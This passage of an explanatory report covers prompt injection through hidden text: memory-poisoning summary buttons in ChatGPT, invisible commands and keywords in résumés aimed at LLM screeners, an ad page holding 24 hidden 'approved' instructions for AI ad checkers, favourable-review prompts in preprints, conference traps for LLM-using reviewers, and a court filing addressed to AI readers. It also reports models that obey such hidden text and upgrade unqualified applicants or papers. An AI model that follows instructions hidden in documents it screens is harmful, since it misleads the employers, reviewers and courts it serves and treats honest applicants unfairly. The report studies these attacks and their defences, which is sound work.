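ChatGPT's original memory, from 2024, saved individual notes and relied on strong cues such as the word "remember", which most of the buttons use. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company began replacing this with a summary that a background process compiles from past chats. A single click might have less effect on such a summary, or the summary might include the name of the company behind the button even if the prompt doesn't ask ChatGPT to remember it. Pulipaka and colleagues ran their tests before the change, so their results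 don't show which is more likely.

### Finding and deleting an entry

A user can hover over a summary button before clicking it to see the link's address, which contains the prepared text. If the assistant opens with the text already in the message box, the user can delete the request before sending it. The user can also paste the article's address into a temporary ChatGPT chat instead, which OpenAI says does not create or update memories.

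In ChatGPT, the memory controls are under Settings > Personalization > Memory. Depending on the version, the user sees either a list of saved entries or a summary that they can correct. The summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT may use, so if a company's name is missing, that doesn't prove that the memory has no entry about it. A "Sources" label under an answer may show which memory or past chat influenced it, but the label doesn't show everything either.

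Deleting the chat containing the button's text may not delete a memory saved from it. If the user deletes only the memory, the chat stays in the history and ChatGPT may draw on it again. OpenAI therefore advises deleting both. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but does not delete it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot users can delete individual saved memories or turn the feature off under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories. Microsoft also gives companies search queries that find suspicious links in their email and Teams messages and identify employees who clicked them. A match shows only that someone received or clicked a link, so the company still has to check that person's saved memories to see whether the link had any effect.

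## Hidden text in résumés

About 1% of résumés contain hidden text that seems meant to influence the employer's screening software. Most of it lists skills, and very little contains commands. In laboratory tests, one sentence can move a less experienced applicant from near the bottom of a list of ten to first place, but nobody seems to have measured how hidden text affects real hiring.

### From a file to a ranking

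Suppose the company that makes the Ostrel kettle advertises for a data analyst who knows SQL, a database language, and gets 300 applications. Products differ, but screening software typically does something like this:

1. It extracts the text from each file. A PDF stores the colour, size and position of every character, but extraction usually keeps only the characters, including hidden ones.
2. It sorts the text into fields, such as skills, employers and education.
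3. It compares the fields with the job's requirements and may drop applicants who lack an essential keyword.
4. A model scores or ranks the remaining applicants, and a recruiter starts at the top of the list.

If an applicant hides the word "SQL" in white text, parsing software can put it in the skills field and get the résumé past the keyword check, even if no LLM is involved. A command to rate the applicant highly doesn't belong in any field, so the software may discard it before a model sees it. Such a command is more likely to work when the model reads the full text. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a naive design that pastes the extracted text directly after the employer's instructions, with nothing to mark where the instructions end.

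Applicants were hiding keywords before employers used LLMs. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) describes people pasting entire job descriptions into their résumés in invisible white text to get more keyword matches. HR professionals told Fortune (2024) that the trick wasn't very effective.

### The hireEZ study

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the best count in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the study, and flagged 2,030 of them. The earlier scans of public web pages found only 48 injections promoting job candidates, but few people publish the résumés they send to employers.

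The résumés came from hireEZ's product for matching applicants to jobs and from the applicant tracking systems that employers use to store and sort applications.

| | Matching product | Tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Hidden keywords, as a share of those flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
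| Commands, as a share of those flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Commands, as a share of all résumés | 0.11% | 0.04% |

The researchers built two detectors. The cheaper one starts with rules that flag text that is smaller than 4 points, is nearly the same colour as its background, or leaves almost no ink on the page. About 2% of résumés contain such text. GPT-5 then judges whether the flagged passages are attempts at manipulation or accidents, such as fragments of a watermark. This takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé.

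The other detector uses a model to compare pictures of the pages with the extracted text and identify words missing from the pictures. It takes 25 seconds and costs 134 times as much, so the researchers used the cheaper detector for the full count.

They tested both detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching product and checked a sample of the results by hand. The product's other résumés lacked a valid result from one or both detectors, mostly because the picture-based detector timed out on long documents.

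| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Picture-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate from these checks that 86.1% of the cheaper detector's flags are correct, compared with 92.7% for the picture-based one. The cheaper detector's false alarms were mainly decorative text and leftovers from templates or file conversion. The picture-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden.

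### Skills, not orders

Commands to a model appear in roughly 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or about one in 1,400. Most of these combine several techniques, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions followed by a ready-made verdict. Just over a quarter are as simple as "Hire Me". The researchers found none of the machine-optimised gibberish that some laboratory attacks use.

Lists of skills were the most common hidden keywords. Other applicants hid work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The researchers did not check whether these claims were true, and an applicant may well hide skills they really have so that the software counts them.

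Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords dominate because they are more reliable than commands. Keywords can get into the structured fields and affect the score in almost any system, while a command only works if a model reads and follows it. Habit could be another reason, since career advice about white text is older than LLM screening.

General-purpose injection detectors did badly on these résumés. The researchers tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden manipulation. Two found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés. The third found 87% but also flagged nearly every honest one. Such tools mostly look for commands, so they can miss a hidden list of programming languages, which is normal in a résumé and suspicious only because a human reader can't see it.

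### Is 1% a lower bound?

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound because their detector may have missed some cases. But the detector also raised false alarms, which inflate the figure.

The cheaper detector flagged 793 of the 62,029 résumés. Manual checks suggest that about 683 of these were genuine and 110 were not. The picture-based detector found another 41 genuine cases, bringing the total to about 724. The flagged count is therefore about 69 too high, unless both detectors missed at least 69 other genuine cases.

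That would take one missed case in every 880 résumés that neither detector flagged. The researchers checked 100 of those résumés and found no missed cases, but at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none 89% of the time, so their check can't show whether the 1% is too high or too low.

Finding no cases in 100 résumés is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 of the 61,151. The true rate in this group could be from 1.2% to about 4%. For the full set of résumés, removing 14% of the flags as false alarms and assuming no misses gives a rate of 0.9%. That estimate also assumes the detector was equally accurate on the tracking-system résumés, which the researchers did not check by hand.

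"Genuine" here means the text was hidden and looked like an attempt to influence screening. It doesn't prove the applicant added it. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* mentions templates as one way the practice spreads, and someone who downloads a template may not know what is in it.

### A peak in 2024

In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

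In 2025, the rates of hidden text in the tracking systems returned to their level before the peak. That year's rates don't support the noticeable increase over the past one to two years reported in the paper's summary, or Duke University's description of the trend as accelerating quickly. Zhang and colleagues think that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that applicants later grew more cautious as employers became aware of the practice. Some applicants may also have switched to methods the detector misses.

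The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching product kept growing even though the rate fell by a third, so the total number of résumés must have grown by more than half. Employers had more cases to deal with because they received more applications.

Commands are more common in the matching product's résumés, which are more recent, and the researchers see this as a possible sign that the practice is growing. But the two sources also cover different applicants, which could explain the difference.

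### Why 41% of job seekers admit to it

The 1% figure seems hard to reconcile with a survey published in November 2025, in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using "prompt injections, hidden text designed to bypass AI filters". Of those who didn't use hidden text, 52% said they were considering it. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, sponsored the survey. According to Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), the survey covered 4,136 people in four countries, including 1,200 US job seekers. The announcement doesn't include the exact question or how Greenhouse found its respondents.

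Paoli (2025), in *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*, reports that hidden text was most common in IT, at 65%, and in banking or finance, at 54%. Paoli presents these as percentages of the people who use hidden text, but they add up to more than 100%, so they are presumably the shares of job seekers in each sector who use it.

Greenhouse, which handles some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. That is far below the 41% the company reported from a survey the same year.

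The figures differ partly because the survey counts people who have used hidden text at least once, while the platform counts résumés. But for both figures to be right, the 41% would have to hide text in only about one application in 40, assuming they apply as often as everyone else. That seems unlikely, because people tend to reuse a résumé once they have edited it. Missed cases can't explain the gap either, since even the upper limit from the hireEZ checks is about 4%.

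The survey's wording is a more likely explanation. Three quarters of the US job seekers said they use AI. Someone who had asked a chatbot to add keywords from the job advertisement to a résumé might well say yes to a question about getting past AI filters, even if all the text was visible. Nobody outside the company can check this without the question's exact wording.

ManpowerGroup, the largest US staffing firm, reports finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. This may include hidden text of any kind, but the hireEZ rules also caught accidental cases and flagged only about 2% of résumés. ManpowerGroup may define hidden text more loosely or have a different mix of applicants.

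The survey also found that 22% of US hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. This could be true even if few résumés contain hidden text. If 1% do, a manager who receives 25 résumés has a 22% chance of getting at least one with hidden text.

The sources also disagree about who hides text. Greenhouse told The Independent that rates were higher for jobs in tech, crypto and cybersecurity. In the hireEZ data, technology has the most cases, but only because it has so many applicants, and its rate is close to the average. People with doctorates had the lowest rate, just under 0.6%, but this is based on a dozen cases.

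### Ten applicants and one sentence

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a command could achieve if the model did read it. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, they had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job that required five years' experience. They then added one sentence to an applicant's résumé and had the model rank all ten again. The sentence added no qualifications and either praised the applicant or ordered the model to rank them first. The models received the résumés as plain text, so the experiment skipped the extraction and sorting steps.

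The researchers repeated this over 100 rounds, shuffling the order of the résumés each time, and calculated two measures:

rank gain = average of (rank without the sentence − rank with it)

success rate = rounds in which the applicant's rank improved ÷ all rounds

In one test, all ten applicants had five years' experience. In another, five had ten years and five had five.

| Applicant | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2: gain | Success | GPT-4o mini: gain | Success |
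|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same experience as everyone else | Praise | 4.2 | 86% | 0.6 | 7% |
| Same experience as everyone else | Command | 4.1 | 85% | 2.4 | 60% |
| Ten years, mixed group | Praise | 1.5 | 59% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Ten years, mixed group | Command | 2.0 | 79% | 1.0 | 49% |
| Five years, mixed group | Praise | 3.0 | 41% | 0.0 | 7% |
| Five years, mixed group | Command | 6.5 | 93% | 2.6 | 46% |

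DeepSeek's results are close to the highest possible. When all ten applicants are equal, the average starting rank is 5.5, so someone who always moved to first place would gain 4.5 places on average. The success rate couldn't exceed 90%, because an applicant who is already first can't rise.

The 6.5-place gain is for an applicant with five years' experience in the mixed group. If the model ranks by experience, the five weaker applicants take places six to ten, averaging eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places gives an average rank of 1.5. That average includes the 7% of rounds in which the command failed. In the rounds where it worked, the applicant rose about seven places on average, from eighth to first.

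Baxi and colleagues write that a weaker applicant can occasionally outrank stronger ones, but with this model and this command, it happened nearly every time. If the Ostrel company interviewed the top three, the applicant would get an interview in place of someone with twice the experience.

The more experienced applicants gained less partly because they had less room to rise. They started in third place on average, so they could gain at most two places, and with the command they gained 1.96.

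GPT-4o mini was much less responsive, especially to praise, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The test also covered only one job, the résumés all used the same template, and even the weaker applicants met the minimum requirement. Real applicants differ in many ways that could either outweigh the effect of one sentence or make the model more likely to follow it.

### When most applicants cheat

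The advantage shrinks as more applicants add the sentence. With DeepSeek and ten equal applicants, the rank gain fell steadily as the number using it grew, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% had added it.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. If *k* of the ten applicants add the sentence and the model always ranks them above the rest, then on average

gain for those who add it = (10 − *k*) ÷ 2 places

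loss for those who don't = *k* ÷ 2 places

If one of ten applicants cheats, that applicant gains 4.5 places on average and each honest applicant loses half a place. If five cheat, they gain an average of 2.5 places each and the honest applicants lose 2.5 each. If all ten cheat, nobody gains on average.

But arithmetic alone would not bring the success rate close to zero so soon. If eight applicants had the sentence and the model still ranked them all above the others, about two thirds would move up. The sentence therefore seems to have had less effect on the model once most résumés contained it.

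This collapse is probably a long way off in real hiring. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, an applicant in a pool of ten who adds some has a 91% chance of being the only one. Commands are rarer still, so real applicants who use them are in the situation where the experiment found the largest gains. If the survey's 41% were right, the advantage would already be much smaller.

### Which hidden text works best

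Applicants mostly hide keywords, but keywords were usually the weakest method that Mu, Liu and colleagues tested in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025). They chose 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements and had models classify each person as a strong match, a potential match or no match. An attack succeeded if hidden text raised the classification. They tested commands, keywords, invented work experience, and false notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements.

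| Model | Command | Keywords | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |

Keywords had the lowest success rate in ten of the twelve model settings tested, and false notices about the requirements usually had the highest. The models read whole profiles with no keyword check beforehand, so the result doesn't prove that applicants who hide keywords are choosing badly. In a system that drops anyone without "SQL" in the skills field, a hidden keyword could be the only one of the four methods that helps.

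Some of the lower rates could be chance, since a model may rate a borderline applicant differently on a second run. The very high rates for GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning are also odd. At that setting, the model upgrades nearly everyone whatever the hidden text contains, so it may be reacting to something other than the content.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a smaller test. Three people with hiring experience judged 61 pairs and all agreed that 19 of the applicants were unsuitable. The models upgraded 5.3% of these applicants to a potential or strong match without hidden text, compared with an average of 42.2% across all the models and methods when hidden text was added.

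The same annotators gave identical answers for only 20 of the 61 pairs, so most decisions were far from clear. The models also differed on 463 pairs without manipulation, where a DeepSeek model accepted 80% of applicants and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%. An honest applicant's chances can depend more on which model the employer uses than on whether a rival cheats.

### Does reasoning help?

In the same study, the average success rate of attacks on GPT-5 mini fell from about 95% to 21% when the model reasoned at length before answering. A small Qwen3 model also resisted attacks better with reasoning switched on. However, more reasoning made little difference overall for the open model GPT OSS 120B, and it made attacks that used invented experience more effective.

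Wirth looked at what a model writes when an attack succeeds. The case study used two versions of Qwen3 30B, one with reasoning and one without, and three invented applicants for a data science job. The weakest was a former supermarket cashier with a business degree. Both versions initially chose the best-qualified applicant, a computational linguist with a doctorate, but both recommended the cashier after Wirth hid a command in the cashier's résumé.

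The standard version's argument was based on invented technical experience, which a recruiter could disprove by looking at the résumé. The reasoning version's argument was that the cashier, a native German speaker, would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. This is harder to refute because it starts from a fact.

When the hidden text contained instructions to make more absurd arguments, the reasoning version revealed them by repeating their language. According to its recommendation, the applicant's basic SQL had been "reframed as" something more impressive.

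Wirth's case study suggests that when an attack on a reasoning model succeeds, the recruiter may find the result more convincing. Wirth describes individual outputs and gives no success rates, so the case study doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning often reduces successful attacks.

### What employers do about it

Some employers find hidden text with simple methods. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, spotted a command at the bottom of a résumé after changing all the text to black. Other employers find hidden text by chance or with software. People Matters reports that the head of InnoCaption, a captioning company, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job.

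ManpowerGroup keeps updating its software, though some prompts still get through. One applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot. HireEZ has added both its detectors to its products. Greenhouse's chief executive told The Independent that very few companies have policies on what applicants may do with AI.

Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) lists other measures, including hidden-text detectors, structured questions about essential requirements and more weight on verified skills. It also recommends converting résumés to plain text, which it says removes the advantage of invisible text. Conversion alone doesn't remove that advantage, because the hidden words remain in the converted text. It helps if the software removes hidden text first or a recruiter reads the converted version, as Taylor in effect did.

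Barach's software combines such filtering with markers that tell the model which text came from the applicant. On 104 invented documents, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero. But Barach tested the software on a simulated screener, a program written to obey commands only when they appear outside the markers. A real LLM may also obey commands inside them.

Recruiters differ over how to treat applicants they catch hiding text. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicant. Taylor phoned his applicant to discuss it, and says some managers see the trick as a sign of original thinking.

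Automatically rejecting flagged résumés would also exclude innocent applicants. At the accuracy Zhang and colleagues measured, about 14 of every 100 résumés that their cheaper detector flags are false alarms. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both of their detectors flagged, and all were correctly flagged. Requiring both detectors to agree would therefore avoid most of these mistakes, but it would miss about 30% of the known cases.

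Telling the model to be strict also makes it reject more honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues added a rule to reject anyone trying to cheat, attack success fell by about 10 percentage points, but the share of honest applicants the model accepted also fell, from 46.2% to 33.7%. When they combined the rule with special training to recognise injected instructions, attack success fell by 26 points and honest acceptances fell to 26.8%, so the model rejected more than two fifths of the honest applicants who would otherwise have passed. The rule did almost nothing against false notices about the job's requirements.

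### Has anyone been hired because of it?

In the best-known success story, from the *New York Times* article, a recent graduate applied for about 60 psychology jobs with an ordinary résumé and got one interview. After adding a hidden prompt, she applied for about 30 more, got six interviews and was hired as a behavioural technician.

This is unlikely to be pure luck. If both versions of the résumé had been equally likely to get interviews, at least six of her seven would have come from the second batch only about once in 200 times. But she may have applied for different jobs, or at a better time of year. The reporter also heard about her because she had succeeded. If thousands of people tried the trick and it did nothing, a few would still see a jump like hers. She also couldn't know whether a model had read any of her applications.

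Other applicants had mixed results. Fame Razak, a London consultant, received five interview invitations within days of adding a prompt, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. Tom Oliver, the applicant Taylor phoned, didn't get the job. Recruiters interviewed for Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* warn that the trick doesn't work and will probably lead to rejection, but they only know about the applicants they caught.

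It isn't clear how often a model reads résumés. The *Times* article cites a World Economic Forum figure that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank them. But only 25% of hiring managers in the Greenhouse survey said they use AI to screen applicants, according to UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*. Managers may not know what their company's software does, and "AI" can mean a keyword filter.

None of the studies can settle whether hidden text helps applicants get interviews or job offers. The hireEZ résumés came without records of hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on working systems. Baxi and colleagues measured rankings but not interviews or job offers. A direct test would send employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one with hidden text and one without, and count the replies to each. Researchers have long used this method to study discrimination in hiring, but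 using it here would mean deceiving employers and taking places on shortlists from real applicants.

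## Advertisements, academic papers and court filings written for an AI reviewer

Advertising platforms run or reject advertisements, conferences accept or reject papers, and judges grant or deny motions. If an LLM reads the document and recommends the decision, hidden text needs to change only one word of the recommendation, such as "reject" to "accept". People have tried this in all three settings, but nobody seems to have confirmed a case in which it led to a real approval, acceptance or ruling.

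As with résumés, the author knows what question a model would have to answer, but often doesn't know whether a model will read the document.

### The "military glasses" advertisement

Large platforms receive too many advertisements for people to read them all. Software typically checks each ad and the page it links to, approves ads that look acceptable, rejects clear violations and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. People also handle appeals and complaints about ads already running. A fraudulent advertiser needs the software to approve the ad outright, because a human reviewer may recognise the scam.

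In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page that seems designed to trick an AI ad checker into approving it. The page advertises "military glasses" with a fake special discount and invented customer comments. Clicking the discount button reveals a "Buy Now" button, which leads to a shop on another site. Hidden text tells the ad checker that it has new instructions, claims that a compliance team has already validated the content, and repeats the word "approved".

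Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on this page, all meant to get approval. The advertiser made some of the text invisible, put some in code that browsers don't display, and encoded or translated other versions. About three quarters of the pages with injections in Unit 42's telemetry contain only one attempt.

Using many versions makes sense if a filter might catch most of them but miss one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the 24 worked would be

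1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

However, the attempts are not independent, because the same model reads all of them. If it ignores one order to approve the ad, it will probably ignore the others. Two dozen hidden orders are also easier to detect than one.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in use. Some press reports say otherwise, perhaps because Unit 42's own heading calls the case a "bypass".

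Getting past AI content moderation makes up 9.5% of the aims behind the injections Unit 42 detected in its telemetry. This figure does not measure how many advertisements contain injections. Unit 42 describes the glasses page as the first case of AI ad review evasion it had observed. If Unit 42 counts every injected prompt separately, this page alone could account for much of the 9.5%, since its 24 prompts would be 9.5% of about 250.

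### Hidden requests in preprints

Conferences and journals ask several researchers to review a paper before publishing it. Some reviewers use LLMs, with or without permission. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with hidden prompts meant to get good reviews. Preprints are manuscripts posted online before formal peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to the article's text in AI Incident Database's *Positive review only* (2025). The institutions included Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. Most of the papers were in computer science, according to the passage Schneier quotes in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

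Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden prompts, all on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three contained only a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with four strengths to praise and some trivial faults, such as figure formatting, to mention as weaknesses. Searches of four other preprint servers found none.

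Lin searched public copies for known phrases, so the true number is probably higher. The search would have missed hidden text that an author put in the version sent to reviewers and removed before posting the paper online.

Some authors admitted that the prompts were inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. A Waseda professor defended the practice as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans, iAfrica reported.

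### How much hidden text changes a review

*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the prompts found in real preprints and saw no clear effect. The model still highlighted negatives when the prompt told it not to, and it gave the paper under review a very high rating even without the prompt.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Simple hidden prompts raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without them, so an attack on those models could add little.

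Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, avoided this problem by measuring the effect on papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. They gave 12 models 898 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without a hidden instruction to write a positive review. The table shows the results for six of the models on papers from ICLR 2025. Its last column is the product of the other two.

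| Model | Papers scored below 8 without hidden text | Of those, raised to 8 or more | Raised, as a share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.3% | 65.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 62.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.4% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash raised most of its low scores, but it gave few, so the hidden text changed the outcome for only about one paper in twelve. The effect was larger for papers from NeurIPS 2022, where the same model scored 44% below 8 and the hidden text raised 29% of all papers in that set to 8 or more. GPT-4o mini raised more than 90% of its low scores on the two older sets of papers, while GPT-5.4 never raised more than 5% of its own.

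In further tests with Gemini 3 Flash, the wording and position of the instruction affected the results, but repeating it up to nine times did not consistently help. This is another reason to doubt that the glasses advertiser's 24 attempts were much more likely to succeed than a single attempt, although the advertiser also varied its methods.

Asking for a specific score can work better than asking for praise in general. In tests described in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), general requests raised ratings only modestly and left the listed strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged. When papers contained hidden instructions to give a score of 10, which the models had never given otherwise, GPT-4o mini gave it to nearly 57% of them. GPT-5 mini was considerably less susceptible.

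Medical researchers have reported even higher success rates. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, asked four models whether to accept or reject 180 manuscripts on critical care and cardiology. They then hid a request for the opposite verdict in each manuscript and asked again. The models changed their verdicts 84.4% of the time, ranging from 57.2% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. When told to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript, the models still changed their verdicts 76.8% of the time.

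These percentages say little about what an author could gain. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so 643 of the 720 hidden requests asked for rejection, which no author wants. The other 77 asked for acceptance:

| Hidden request | Verdict changed | Verdict changed despite a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reject (643 cases) | 86% | 81% |
| Accept (77 cases) | 75% | 40% |

Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warnings don't meaningfully reduce susceptibility, but the warning almost halved the rate for requests to accept. The models accepted nearly everything, so they might have accepted some of the 77 manuscripts on a second reading even without hidden text.

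Detecting the hidden text did not always stop a model from changing its verdict. With the warning, DeepSeek detected the text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its verdict in 99%. Claude detected it in 99% and changed its verdict in 39%.

Hidden text can also make a model worse at finding errors. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, planted flaws in copies of a urology paper and had three small, older models review them. Hidden praise raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from zero to nearly 100% and lowered the share that found all the planted flaws from 18.9% to 8.5%. When told to be strict, two of the models still recommended acceptance, while GPT-4o mini recommended minor revisions. The experiment used only one base paper, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for others.

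None of these studies measured whether hidden text got a paper accepted at a real conference or journal. Several people usually review each paper, and an editor or committee makes the decision. At least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted, according to an analysis cited in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*. If such reviews were distributed at random, a paper with four reviews would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one. Even then, the hidden text would have no effect unless the reviewer had given the model the paper itself, rather than only asking it to polish some notes.

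The chance is much higher when a conference runs the model itself. Lin explains that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has provided an AI-generated review of every paper alongside human reviews since its 2026 edition. The AI reviews don't include scores, which limits what an author could gain by manipulating them.

### Rules for authors, traps for reviewers

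The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement on hidden prompts to its *Publication Ethics* page in July 2025. ICML treats a prompt meant to obtain a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even if reviewers are forbidden to use LLMs. It compares this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. The organisers found a handful of such prompts in papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

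ICLR 2026 also classes hidden instructions to LLMs as misconduct, according to Li and colleagues. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an anonymous post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes how a major conference rejected a paper for containing a hidden prompt. The conference's policies didn't explicitly forbid hidden prompts, and the author had added this one without consulting the co-authors.

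Rules on whether reviewers may use AI vary more. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance, according to figures Lin cites. ICML 2026 had one policy (Policy A) that banned LLMs and another (Policy B) that allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

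To enforce Policy A, the organisers hid text in the submissions themselves:

1. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review.
3. They looked for the phrases in the reviews, and a person checked every match.

The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never write both phrases by accident. The organisers calculated a 0.01% chance that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review.

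Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference organisers had flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs (Policy A). That is about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher, because the organisers didn't penalise anyone for using LLMs under Policy B.

ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the 398 reviewers designated to review in return for those submissions had broken the rule. The announcement first gave the number as 506, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

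The method probably missed many violations. The trap was publicly known for most of the review period, and a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues think it may catch only the most careless people, who paste a model's output directly into the review form. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

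The trap also provides the best available evidence that hidden text in a paper can affect real reviews. In 795 cases, an LLM followed the hidden instruction and the reviewer submitted the result, presumably without noticing. But adding two phrases to a review is a much smaller change than changing its verdict, so a model that follows the trap's instruction might still refuse to recommend a bad paper.

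NeurIPS 2026 also used hidden prompts, which some reviewers mistook for attempts by authors to cheat. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, initially rejected a paper for this reason but changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but other reviewers may have penalised them without asking.

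Auer argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of AI-generated reviews that had taken no effort.

The telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. One reviewer found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her. If the NeurIPS organisers relied on a few common phrases, they were more likely to accuse reviewers falsely than ICML was with its random pairs. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the prompts in detail, so outsiders can't tell what else they checked.

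### Were the authors setting traps too?

The Waseda professor's defence has some basis. ICML confirmed that reviewers use LLMs against the rules, and an author who receives a careless AI-generated review has little chance of proving that an LLM wrote it. ICML also explicitly accepts hidden prompts designed to detect LLM use by reviewers.

Lin replies that a genuine trap would not benefit the author. It might tell the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer immediately. All 18 papers instead contained requests for favourable treatment. Such a request is also a poor test, because a positive review doesn't prove that a model wrote it. ICML's random phrases, by contrast, reveal that a reviewer used an LLM without affecting the verdict.

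Lin does not assume that all the authors were trying to cheat. Many of the prompts are nearly identical, which suggests that people copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. He therefore calls their use a questionable research practice, which is less serious than deliberate misconduct. ICML's statement is stricter but also depends on intent.

### A court filing in Connecticut

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion that contained hidden instructions in tiny white letters. The instructions were for any AI model reading the document to agree with it and to help reverse the Connecticut Superior Court's denial of an earlier motion. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

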